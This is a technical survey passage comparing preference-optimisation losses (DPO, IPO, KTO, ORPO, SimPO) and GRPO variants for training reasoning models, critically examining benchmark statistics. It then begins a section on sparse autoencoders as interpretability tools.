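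Computing $Z(x)$ for a real model would mean adding up every possible response. However, the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios are −0.82 for A and 1.18 for B. Neither equals the response's reward, but they differ by 2, the same amount as the rewards.

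DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Let $h(y)$ be the log ratio for a response, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The margin is

$$\rho = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\rho)$. Training starts at $\rho = 0$, because the model and the reference are still identical. Each step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and holding a dialogue.

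DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but they can behave differently during training. RLHF measures the distance from the reference model on responses generated by the model being trained, while DPO uses only the responses in a fixed data set. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) constructed an example in which training on fixed data gets stuck far from the reference model.

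### One formula for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Tang and colleagues also showed that several preference losses have the form $f(\beta\rho)$ and differ only in the function $f$. Learning which of two responses people prefer is a classification problem, and statisticians had already studied many losses for such problems. Three of them correspond to published methods:

| Method | $f(x)$ | Slope at $x = 0$ | Slope at $x = 2$ |
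|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1 + e^{-x})$ | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| IPO (squared) | $(x - 1)^2$ | −2 | +2 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0,\ 1 - x)$ | −1 | 0 |

At a margin of zero, DPO, SLiC and IPO all increase the margin, and their gradients differ only by a constant factor, which a change of learning rate can offset. At a scaled margin of 2, DPO still increases the margin, but its gradient is about a quarter of its size at zero. SLiC's gradient is zero, and IPO reduces the margin towards 1.

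This matters most when people always prefer the same response. The logistic loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO can push the model ever further from the reference. IPO's inventors designed its squared loss to prevent this. Tang and colleagues reproduced the problem with three responses and perfectly consistent preferences, but they note that real preferences are almost never so consistent.

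The hyperparameter $\beta$ also has a different effect in each loss. Near zero, any smooth $f$ is approximately

$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The middle term increases the margin, and the last term pulls it back toward zero. Their relative strength depends on $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is $\beta$ for the squared loss and $\beta/2$ for the logistic loss, so early in training, DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ behaves much like IPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Researchers often write IPO as $(\rho - 1/(2\beta))^2$, which is the squared loss in the table with $\beta$ doubled, apart from a constant factor.

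Tang and colleagues' analysis connected the existing variants and added three new ones, using losses from the older statistics literature that nobody had yet applied to preferences. To test whether the shape of $f$ matters once $\beta$ suits it, they trained models to summarise text with six losses, including these three. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference, and it reached a similar peak. The squared loss and a truncated version of it peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, another language model compared 2,000 summaries, and the choice of $\beta$ again appeared to matter more than the choice of $f$.

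### What KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Some well-known variants do not fit the form $f(\beta\rho)$. KTO does not need pairs. It learns from single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, such as a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For a good response, its loss is

$$1 - \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right]\right)$$

and for a bad one the sign inside the sigmoid is reversed. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's average distance from the reference model.

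ORPO removes the reference model and combines supervised fine-tuning with preference learning in a single stage:

$$-\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1 - p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1 - p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. The second compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, and a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25.

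SimPO also has no reference model, and it divides each log-probability by the length of the response, $|y|$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token response has a log-probability of −6.9 and a 20-token response has −13.9, but the average per token is −0.69 for both. The target $\gamma$ sets how much higher the preferred response must score. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are hard to set, and replaces them with a single hyperparameter that can be calculated from the data.

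SLiC also fits the general form only partly, because its original version applies the hinge loss to the model's own log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds a supervised term.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared preference losses with reinforcement learning and with methods that imitate the best of several samples. They count 17 algorithms, although their results table lists 18. They used a model with 2 billion parameters and tried three values for each of three hyperparameters per algorithm, for a total of more than 3,500 training runs. A larger model then judged the best version of each against the fine-tuned model it had started from. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

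| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

REINFORCE is one of the oldest and simplest reinforcement learning methods. Early RLHF systems used PPO, which is more complex. DPO and IPO had equal win rates on summaries, but IPO's was 18 points lower on dialogue. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so chance could easily shift it by 7 points either way, but probably not by 18.

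The judge was right about 70 percent of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 80 percent would appear as 62 percent, and the real differences would be larger than those in the table. But if the judge favoured longer responses, for example, the table could show differences that do not exist.

The versions of DPO and IPO in this benchmark also differed from the usual ones. DPO used new preferences collected during training instead of a fixed data set. It did best on summaries with $\beta = 0$. At that value $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$ is constant and the model would learn nothing, so the code must have used $\beta$ in some other way. The results are useful for choosing among these implementations, but they are weak evidence about the published formulas.

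### Twenty variants with five seeds each

Li's comparison of DPO with 19 variants is a more direct test of the losses, because all of them used the same code, data and learning rate. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from pairs of its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy on new problems from the same collection, averaged over five runs:

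| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0026. Li concluded that changes to the loss bring negligible gains and estimated their effect at about 1 point. Li also compared the result to the one for GAN losses.

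The data do not support such a strong conclusion. ORPO would have passed the ordinary significance threshold, with a 95 percent confidence interval for its gain of 1.3 to 6.9 points. At the corrected threshold, the interval widens to roughly −2 to +10, which includes both zero and very large gains. Li states that five seeds gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. But if the standard deviation is as large as DPO's, a standard calculation shows that the gain would have to be about 4.6 points to have that chance of detection at the ordinary threshold, and almost 8 at the corrected one. The study could therefore easily have missed an improvement that developers would care about.

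If ORPO's gain is real, it may come from the supervised fine-tuning term in its loss rather than from the odds ratio. In Li's main comparison, supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4 percent, slightly more than ORPO.

### The seed bug

A bug makes the p-values doubtful. Li found that the code never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so every run used the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. In the appendix, DPO scores 51.18 percent with each of three seeds in the main comparison, but its standard deviation in the table of variants is 2.3 points. The tests depend on that spread, which Li does not explain.

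After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO scored between 48.2 and 49.6 percent, and IPO between 52.0 and 52.5. The same kind of test that Li used for the variants gives a p-value of about 0.011 for this difference, which remains significant after correcting for the three variants in the rerun, but not for all 19.

This 3.2-point gain still doesn't show that a squared loss is better than a logistic one. Both methods used $\beta = 0.1$, but Li wrote IPO in the form that doubles $\beta$. By the approximation above, IPO's pull towards the reference model was four times as strong as DPO's early in training. DPO with a larger $\beta$ might have done just as well.

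### SimPO at two scales

SimPO's poor result may also be partly due to Li's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. With these values, a pair reaches the target only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the preferred response than for the other, which makes a typical token of the preferred response about 150 times as likely as one of the other. Few pairs differ that much, so the loss pushes almost as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly as on the rest. If the preferred response's average is higher by 1, the push is only about 4 percent weaker than if the averages are equal.

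But the same settings worked much better on the model with 7 billion parameters, where SimPO had the highest score. Li describes this as a complete reversal of the ranking. It depends on how strictly the test program requires answers to follow a set format:

| Method at 7 billion parameters | Strict matching (%) | Flexible matching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
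| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible matching, SimPO falls to fourth and DPO leads. Li did not repeat these runs after fixing the seed bug, so the table shows little about how much of the differences is due to chance. Under both matching rules, supervised fine-tuning was the best of the methods that train on fixed data at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion.

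### Comparisons with separate tuning

Li used default settings for all variants and argued that tuning them was unlikely to change the conclusion. But settings can matter a great deal even within a single loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with DPO only, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, they estimated that the best of 16 settings would beat the worst in 84.5 percent of comparisons and the starting model in 73.3 percent. The worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO training.

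No setting was best in every case. The best learning rate generally fell as models grew, and good settings for one data set did not reliably carry over to another. The loss on held-out preference pairs was also a poor guide for choosing settings. On the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat performance.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each loss separately, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They started every method from the same fine-tuned model. They therefore moved ORPO's supervised term into its own stage, and they also added a $\beta$. Both changes improved ORPO. They tested models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on summarising and following instructions, and models with up to 14 billion on mathematics. After tuning, every method did about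 as well as DPO or worse.

Pairwise losses generally gave better results than pointwise ones. The gap appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. Pointwise losses, such as Cal-DPO, push the preferred response's score up and the other's down separately. If the scores are 3 and 1, a pairwise loss treats them the same as 1 and −1, but a pointwise loss still pushes the 1 down. Whether a loss compared odds or used a reference model made little difference.

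This is better evidence than Li's that DPO is hard to beat, because a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the variants' results. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding of similar peak performance for six pairwise losses. But it covers fewer variants and shows that at least one choice in designing a loss matters.

### Data, model size and new samples

Changing the data can have a larger effect than changing the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. They also tried replacing the Reddit data with artificial preferences about news, in which a larger model's summary always counted as the better one. A judge model compared the results with human-written summaries. For a Llama model with 8 billion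 parameters, the win rates on news were:

| Loss | Trained on Reddit preferences (%) | Trained on artificial news preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.3 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 35.3 | 82.4 |

The new data raised the win rates by 32 to 47 points, while the losses differed by at most 16 points on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries had the highest win rate, 83.4 percent, without any preference loss. But the models' outputs became much less varied. The comparison also somewhat favours data over losses, because the artificial preferences came from a stronger model and covered the same kind of text as the test.

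Comparisons of data sets have the same tuning problem as comparisons of losses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared preference data sets by training with DPO, and kept each model's hyperparameters the same across data sets. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best hyperparameters differ between data sets, so some data sets may have done badly because the hyperparameters did not suit them.

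Model size had the largest effect in Li's experiments, about 50 points, but most of this came from pretraining. Before any further training, accuracy was already 31 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and 76 percent at 7 billion. Choosing a model size also doesn't replace choosing a loss, because a developer has to do both.

Li also found that the losses hardly differed on other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on harder mathematics problems, compared with a spread of 19.3 points on the grade-school problems. On three tests of general reasoning, no method changed the model's score by more than 0.3 points, so those tests cannot be used to tell which loss is better.

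Whether a model learns from a fixed data set or from new samples of its own may matter more than the exact loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that, in theory, a method that learns from fixed data is guaranteed to find the best model only if the data cover every kind of response that any candidate model might write. Online methods, which learn from new samples, need data that cover only the best model's responses. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is a short proof, but the data contain only long ones. DPO gets no direct information about short proofs, while a model that generates new responses may write one and get a high reward for it. Some researchers therefore alternate between DPO and collecting preferences about the model's latest responses.

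The experimental evidence is less clear. In Li's study, a version of GRPO that learned from its own new solutions reached 58.0 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 49.1 percent for DPO. But it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and at 0.5 billion parameters it did slightly worse than DPO. Two other versions of GRPO reached only 39.6 and 5.2 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, so the choice of loss still mattered with online sampling.

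## Variants of GRPO for training reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

GRPO, which Li compared with DPO, also has many variants. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a form of PPO that uses fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the model will receive, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO has no critic, so the model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average.

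In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and showed that GRPO could teach a model to reason step by step with rewards only for correct final answers. Other groups struggled to reproduce this. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report in *DAPO* (2025) that plain GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had scored 47 percent with the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. Their own changes to GRPO raised the score to 50 percent. Many later variants also began as fixes for problems researchers met in training.

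### Scoring one group

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.433, which gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then makes the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), skips the division, which gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

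As with RLOO, skipping the division changes how much weight each question gets. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact effect for answers that are either right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The size of the update is proportional to $s$ under GRPO and to $s^2$ under Dr. GRPO:

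| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives a question that the model gets right in one of eight attempts 66 percent of the weight of a question it gets right half the time, while Dr. GRPO gives it only 44 percent. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO's objective, raising a success rate from 5 to 10 percent counts almost twice as much as raising one from 50 to 55 percent. Bay and Yearick leave open whether this extra weight on hard questions produces better models.

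A model trained with either method learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect. Bay and Yearick used one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be of this kind.

### Five components

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide also titled *What Broke & Why*, sorts GRPO's variants by which of five components they change. These are the advantage, the level of the probability ratio, the clipping, the way the loss averages over tokens, and the sampling of answers. Most of them appear in the quantity that GRPO maximises:

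$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The sums run over the $G$ answers in a group and over the tokens $t$ of each answer. $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $L_i$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. The two probabilities differ because training often uses one batch of answers for several updates. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has risen too far when the advantage is positive, or fallen too far when it is negative. The original method also penalises moving away from a reference model, but many variants drop this penalty.

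| Variant | Components | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Advantage, averaging | Divides by neither the standard deviation nor the answer's length |
| DAPO | Clipping, averaging, sampling | Raises the upper limit, weights all tokens in a group equally, replaces unanimous groups |
| GSPO | Ratio | Uses one ratio for the whole answer |
| CISPO | Clipping, averaging | Caps the ratio but keeps the token, weights all tokens equally |

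Verma's map does not include CISPO, but the method fits under these headings.

Dividing by length can make wrong answers longer, because the penalty per token shrinks as the answer grows. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.00058 for one of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias explains part of the growth in answer length that many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. In its experiments, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter.

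Papers disagree about this component. Verma blames the bias on weighting all tokens equally and recommends averaging within each answer first, the step that Dr. GRPO removes. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that DAPO's equal weighting is now the standard "GRPO" loss in common packages such as TRL. A paper that reports a gain over GRPO may therefore have used a baseline that already includes part of DAPO.

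The variants treat the ratio differently. Suppose a right answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Under GRPO, the first token contributes nothing because its ratio exceeds 1.2. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise slightly more but still excludes this token. CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, keeps the token but caps its weight, for example at 1.2. GSPO gives all four tokens the geometric mean of their ratios, 1.02, and clips or keeps the answer as a whole.

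Over hundreds of tokens, this mean stays very close to 1. Verma notes that GSPO therefore uses a clipping range about a thousand times narrower than GRPO's, and that clipping would never take effect at GRPO's value of 0.2. Comparing the two methods with the same clipping range $\epsilon$ would be unfair to GSPO. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that divides each answer into segments.

### Links to DPO and older methods

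Several of these changes reuse older methods. Dr. GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by a constant. CISPO combines REINFORCE with truncated importance sampling, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2008 paper.

GRPO is also close to DPO. Take a group of two, with one right answer $y_+$ and one wrong answer $y_-$, and leave aside clipping, length and the reference penalty. The advantages are 1 and −1, and the GRPO update is

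$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_+) - \nabla \log \pi(y_-)\big)$$

If the same two answers form a preference pair, DPO's update points in the same direction, but its size is $\beta\,\text{sigmoid}(-\beta\rho)$ instead of ½, so it shrinks as the margin $\rho$ grows. DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO keeps generating new answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) extends the connection to larger groups and shows that GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO are all forms of preference optimisation over groups.

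Bay and Yearick promise a similar unification in their title, but they analyze only the advantage and the sampling. DAPO's other changes contributed much of its gain. When DAPO's researchers added the changes one at a time, two new ways of treating answers that ran past the length limit contributed 9 of the 20 points. These two affect the reward and which answers count, and Verma's summary of DAPO omits them. Replacing unanimous groups added 8 points, higher clipping 2, and equal token weights 1. The researchers added the changes in a fixed order, and another order might have divided the credit differently.

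Unifying analyses can also lead to more variants. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) puts several clipping rules into one framework and uses it to propose another variant, ATR-GRPO.

### Conflicting advice and small comparisons

By mid-2025 the inventors of different variants were recommending opposite changes. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each group, REINFORCE++ divides them by that of the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide them at all. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested such choices in one codebase, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, three levels of problem difficulty and six mathematics tests.

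The effect of most techniques depended on the setup. Dropping the standard deviation helped on easy problems, where nearly all answers in a group got the same reward. Equal token weights helped models fresh from pretraining but did little for models already trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues combined just two techniques, equal token weights and division by the batch's standard deviation, into a method they named Lite PPO, which beat both GRPO and DAPO.

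Replacing groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong gave the largest single gain in the DAPO experiments, but it did not help in every setting. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained models on a number puzzle, tested them on general reasoning, and found that DAPO did best without this replacement.

Hou (2026, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with four GRPO variants, using two seeds for each. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent. Hou describes the differences as within the noise, but two runs of the same variant differed by at most 1.8 points. Chance may therefore not explain the whole 4-point range, though two runs per variant give only a very rough estimate of the noise. Dr. GRPO did best, and its two runs beat a single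 run of standard GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 points.

The prompt mattered far more. When Hou replaced a prompt containing three worked examples with the bare question, GRPO reached only 8.9 percent with one seed and 1.3 percent with the other. The untrained model almost never answered the bare question correctly, so in nearly every group all the answers were wrong and received the same reward.

### A 45-point gain that shrank to 4

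Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, tested a variant that still learns from unanimous groups. It gives every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. They called it Sign and pointed out that it is not a new algorithm, because it simply replaces the group's mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5. They trained a model of 9 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on grade-school mathematics:

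| Answers per group | Standard advantage (%) | Sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 81.7 | 85.8 |

Each average comes from seven seeds, except for Sign with groups of eight, which had five. Sign's lead is unlikely to be due to chance at either group size, but it fell from 45 points to 4 when the group size doubled. Doubling the group size took more computation, since the number of training steps stayed the same, but it removed most of the problem that Sign was meant to solve.

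The 45-point gain may also partly reflect an unusually low starting score. The untrained model scored only 25.5 percent, whereas Li measured 76 percent for a smaller model on the same kind of problems. Some of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format. On MATH-500, a harder test, Nie and colleagues describe Sign's gain as "positive but underpowered", so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over.

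The study also adds to the confusion over names, because its "DrGRPO" baseline divides by the standard deviation, a step that Dr. GRPO removed.

### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They did most of the work on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. Instead of comparing scores after a fixed number of steps, they fitted a curve to each run:

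$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, while $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ describe how fast it gets there. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half of its gain after 2,000 hours. The first method leads by 0.35 to 0.33 after 1,000 hours but trails by 0.47 to 0.53 after 10,000 hours, so researchers who compared them only at 1,000 hours would choose the method that does worse in the longer run.

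Three runs of the same recipe put the margin of error for the ceiling at about 0.02. GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss, and CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training. The three ways of dividing the advantage, including GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's, gave similar results. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision, a change outside the loss, had one of the largest effects. It raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them had computed slightly different token probabilities.

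Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss now left the ceiling about the same but made training less efficient. This suggests that much of DAPO's earlier disadvantage came from problems that the rest of the recipe had fixed. CISPO was also less sensitive to its clipping setting, so it remains the safer choice for someone who cannot tune it. MiniMax, which developed CISPO, kept using it for its M2 models (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026).

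### Stability in mixture-of-experts models

GSPO is mainly meant to prevent training from breaking down. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change in the parameters can send a token to different experts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that about 10 percent of the active experts changed after each update of a 30-billion-parameter model. A token's ratio then compares probabilities computed by different experts and can jump sharply. GSPO instead uses the probability of the whole answer, which is steadier. It trained such models without having to store and reuse the earlier choice of experts, a step GRPO had needed.

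Verma's experience is partly consistent with this. One GRPO run on a model of this type collapsed at step 10, but a later short run remained stable, so the failure also depends on the reward, the settings and the length of training.

Why GSPO works is less certain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio as a weight but kept GSPO's clipping of whole answers. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. Hou found something similar on the 1-billion-parameter model, which is not a mixture of experts. When Hou reused each batch of answers for 32 updates, GRPO and GSPO with clipping did as well as training on fresh answers, while two versions without clipping lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. Clipping probably matters more than whether the weight applies to each token or the whole answer.

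### Gains that depend on the test

Some recent variants beat GRPO by more than the noise floor. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared its variant, VEPO, with GRPO on six mathematics tests, using the same three seeds for both. VEPO scored 1.9 to 2.4 points higher in all six pairs of runs, three with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three with a 7-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, VEPO led AEPO, another recent variant, by only 0.4 points on a related measure, and the confidence interval included zero.

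The choice of test can also change how established methods compare. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), GRPO and Dr. GRPO nearly tied on AIME 2024, at 28.9 and 29.6 percent over three seeds. On MATH-500, Dr. GRPO led by 81.6 to 75.5 percent, a gap many times larger than the variation between seeds. This gap is hard to reconcile with Khatri and colleagues' finding of similar results with and without the division, although Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats length.

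Even on a single test, which method scores higher can depend on how many attempts the model gets. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) introduced Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to rare correct solutions. With one attempt per AIME problem, it beat GRPO on one of three seeds and lost on the other two. With 256 attempts, where a single right answer is enough, it won on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. This gain helps when a program can check many answers and pick out the right one, but it does little for a user who asks once.

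## Sparse autoencoders and unlearning methods, 2023 to 2026

Counting right answers is a fairly direct test of whether a GRPO variant works. Some subfields of AI safety research have no such test and rely on proxy metrics, measurable scores used in place of the property researchers care about. Researchers build sparse autoencoders to find the concepts a language model represents internally, but nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the results against. Unlearning methods should remove chosen knowledge from a model, but a model that stops giving an answer may still contain the knowledge. Both subfields have produced many variants, and a variant can beat its predecessors on a proxy metric even if no method in the family achieves the real goal.

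### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token at each layer as a vector, and the numbers in that vector are called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a common explanation, which is that the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

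A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the basic version, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $h$ is much longer than $x$, but most of its entries should be zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

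$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, so it discourages the SAE from using many features at once. Neither term measures whether the language model itself uses these features.

### Variants that change one step

Most SAE variants keep this structure and change a single step:

| Variant | Step | Change |
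|---|---|---|
| TopK | Activation function | Keeps the $k$ largest values for each token |
| BatchTopK | Activation function | Keeps the largest values in a whole batch, $k$ per token on average |
| JumpReLU | Activation function | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero |
| Gated | Encoder | Decides separately which features are active and how strong they are |
| P-annealing | Sparsity penalty | Gradually moves the penalty closer to a count of active features |
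| Matryoshka | Loss | Also makes smaller groups of features reconstruct the input alone |

Suppose the encoder computes (3, 1.2, 0.9, −2) for one token before the activation function. TopK with $k = 1$ turns this into (3, 0, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 turns it into (3, 1.2, 0, 0). If the next token gives (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, −1), TopK keeps the 0.6 and JumpReLU keeps nothing. BatchTopK with $k = 1$ keeps the two largest values across both tokens, 3 and 1.2, which here gives the same result as JumpReLU.

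Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derived three of the activation functions from one formula. Given the raw values $u$, each function returns the non-negative list $v$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

If $R$ is the sum of the values, the solution is to subtract $\lambda$ from each value and then apply ReLU, which becomes ordinary ReLU as $\lambda$ goes to zero. If $R$ counts the nonzero values, the solution is JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. If $R$ only limits the number of nonzero values to $k$, the solution is TopK.

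With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the first token above, the sum penalty gives (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0). Under the counting penalty, keeping a value adds 0.5 to the objective and dropping it adds half its square. Dropping 1.2 would add 0.72, so it stays, but dropping 0.9 adds only 0.405, so the result is (3, 1.2, 0, 0). The functions therefore differ in that the sum penalty weakens every feature it keeps, while the other two leave those features at full strength. Zhu and colleagues attribute the better results of JumpReLU and TopK to their penalties, which enforce sparsity more strongly than ReLU's does.

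They also used the formula to create another variant, AbsTopK, which drops the requirement that values be non-negative, so with $k = 2$ it keeps the 3 and the −2. One feature can then represent two opposites, such as "man" with positive values and "woman" with negative ones.

### SAEBench

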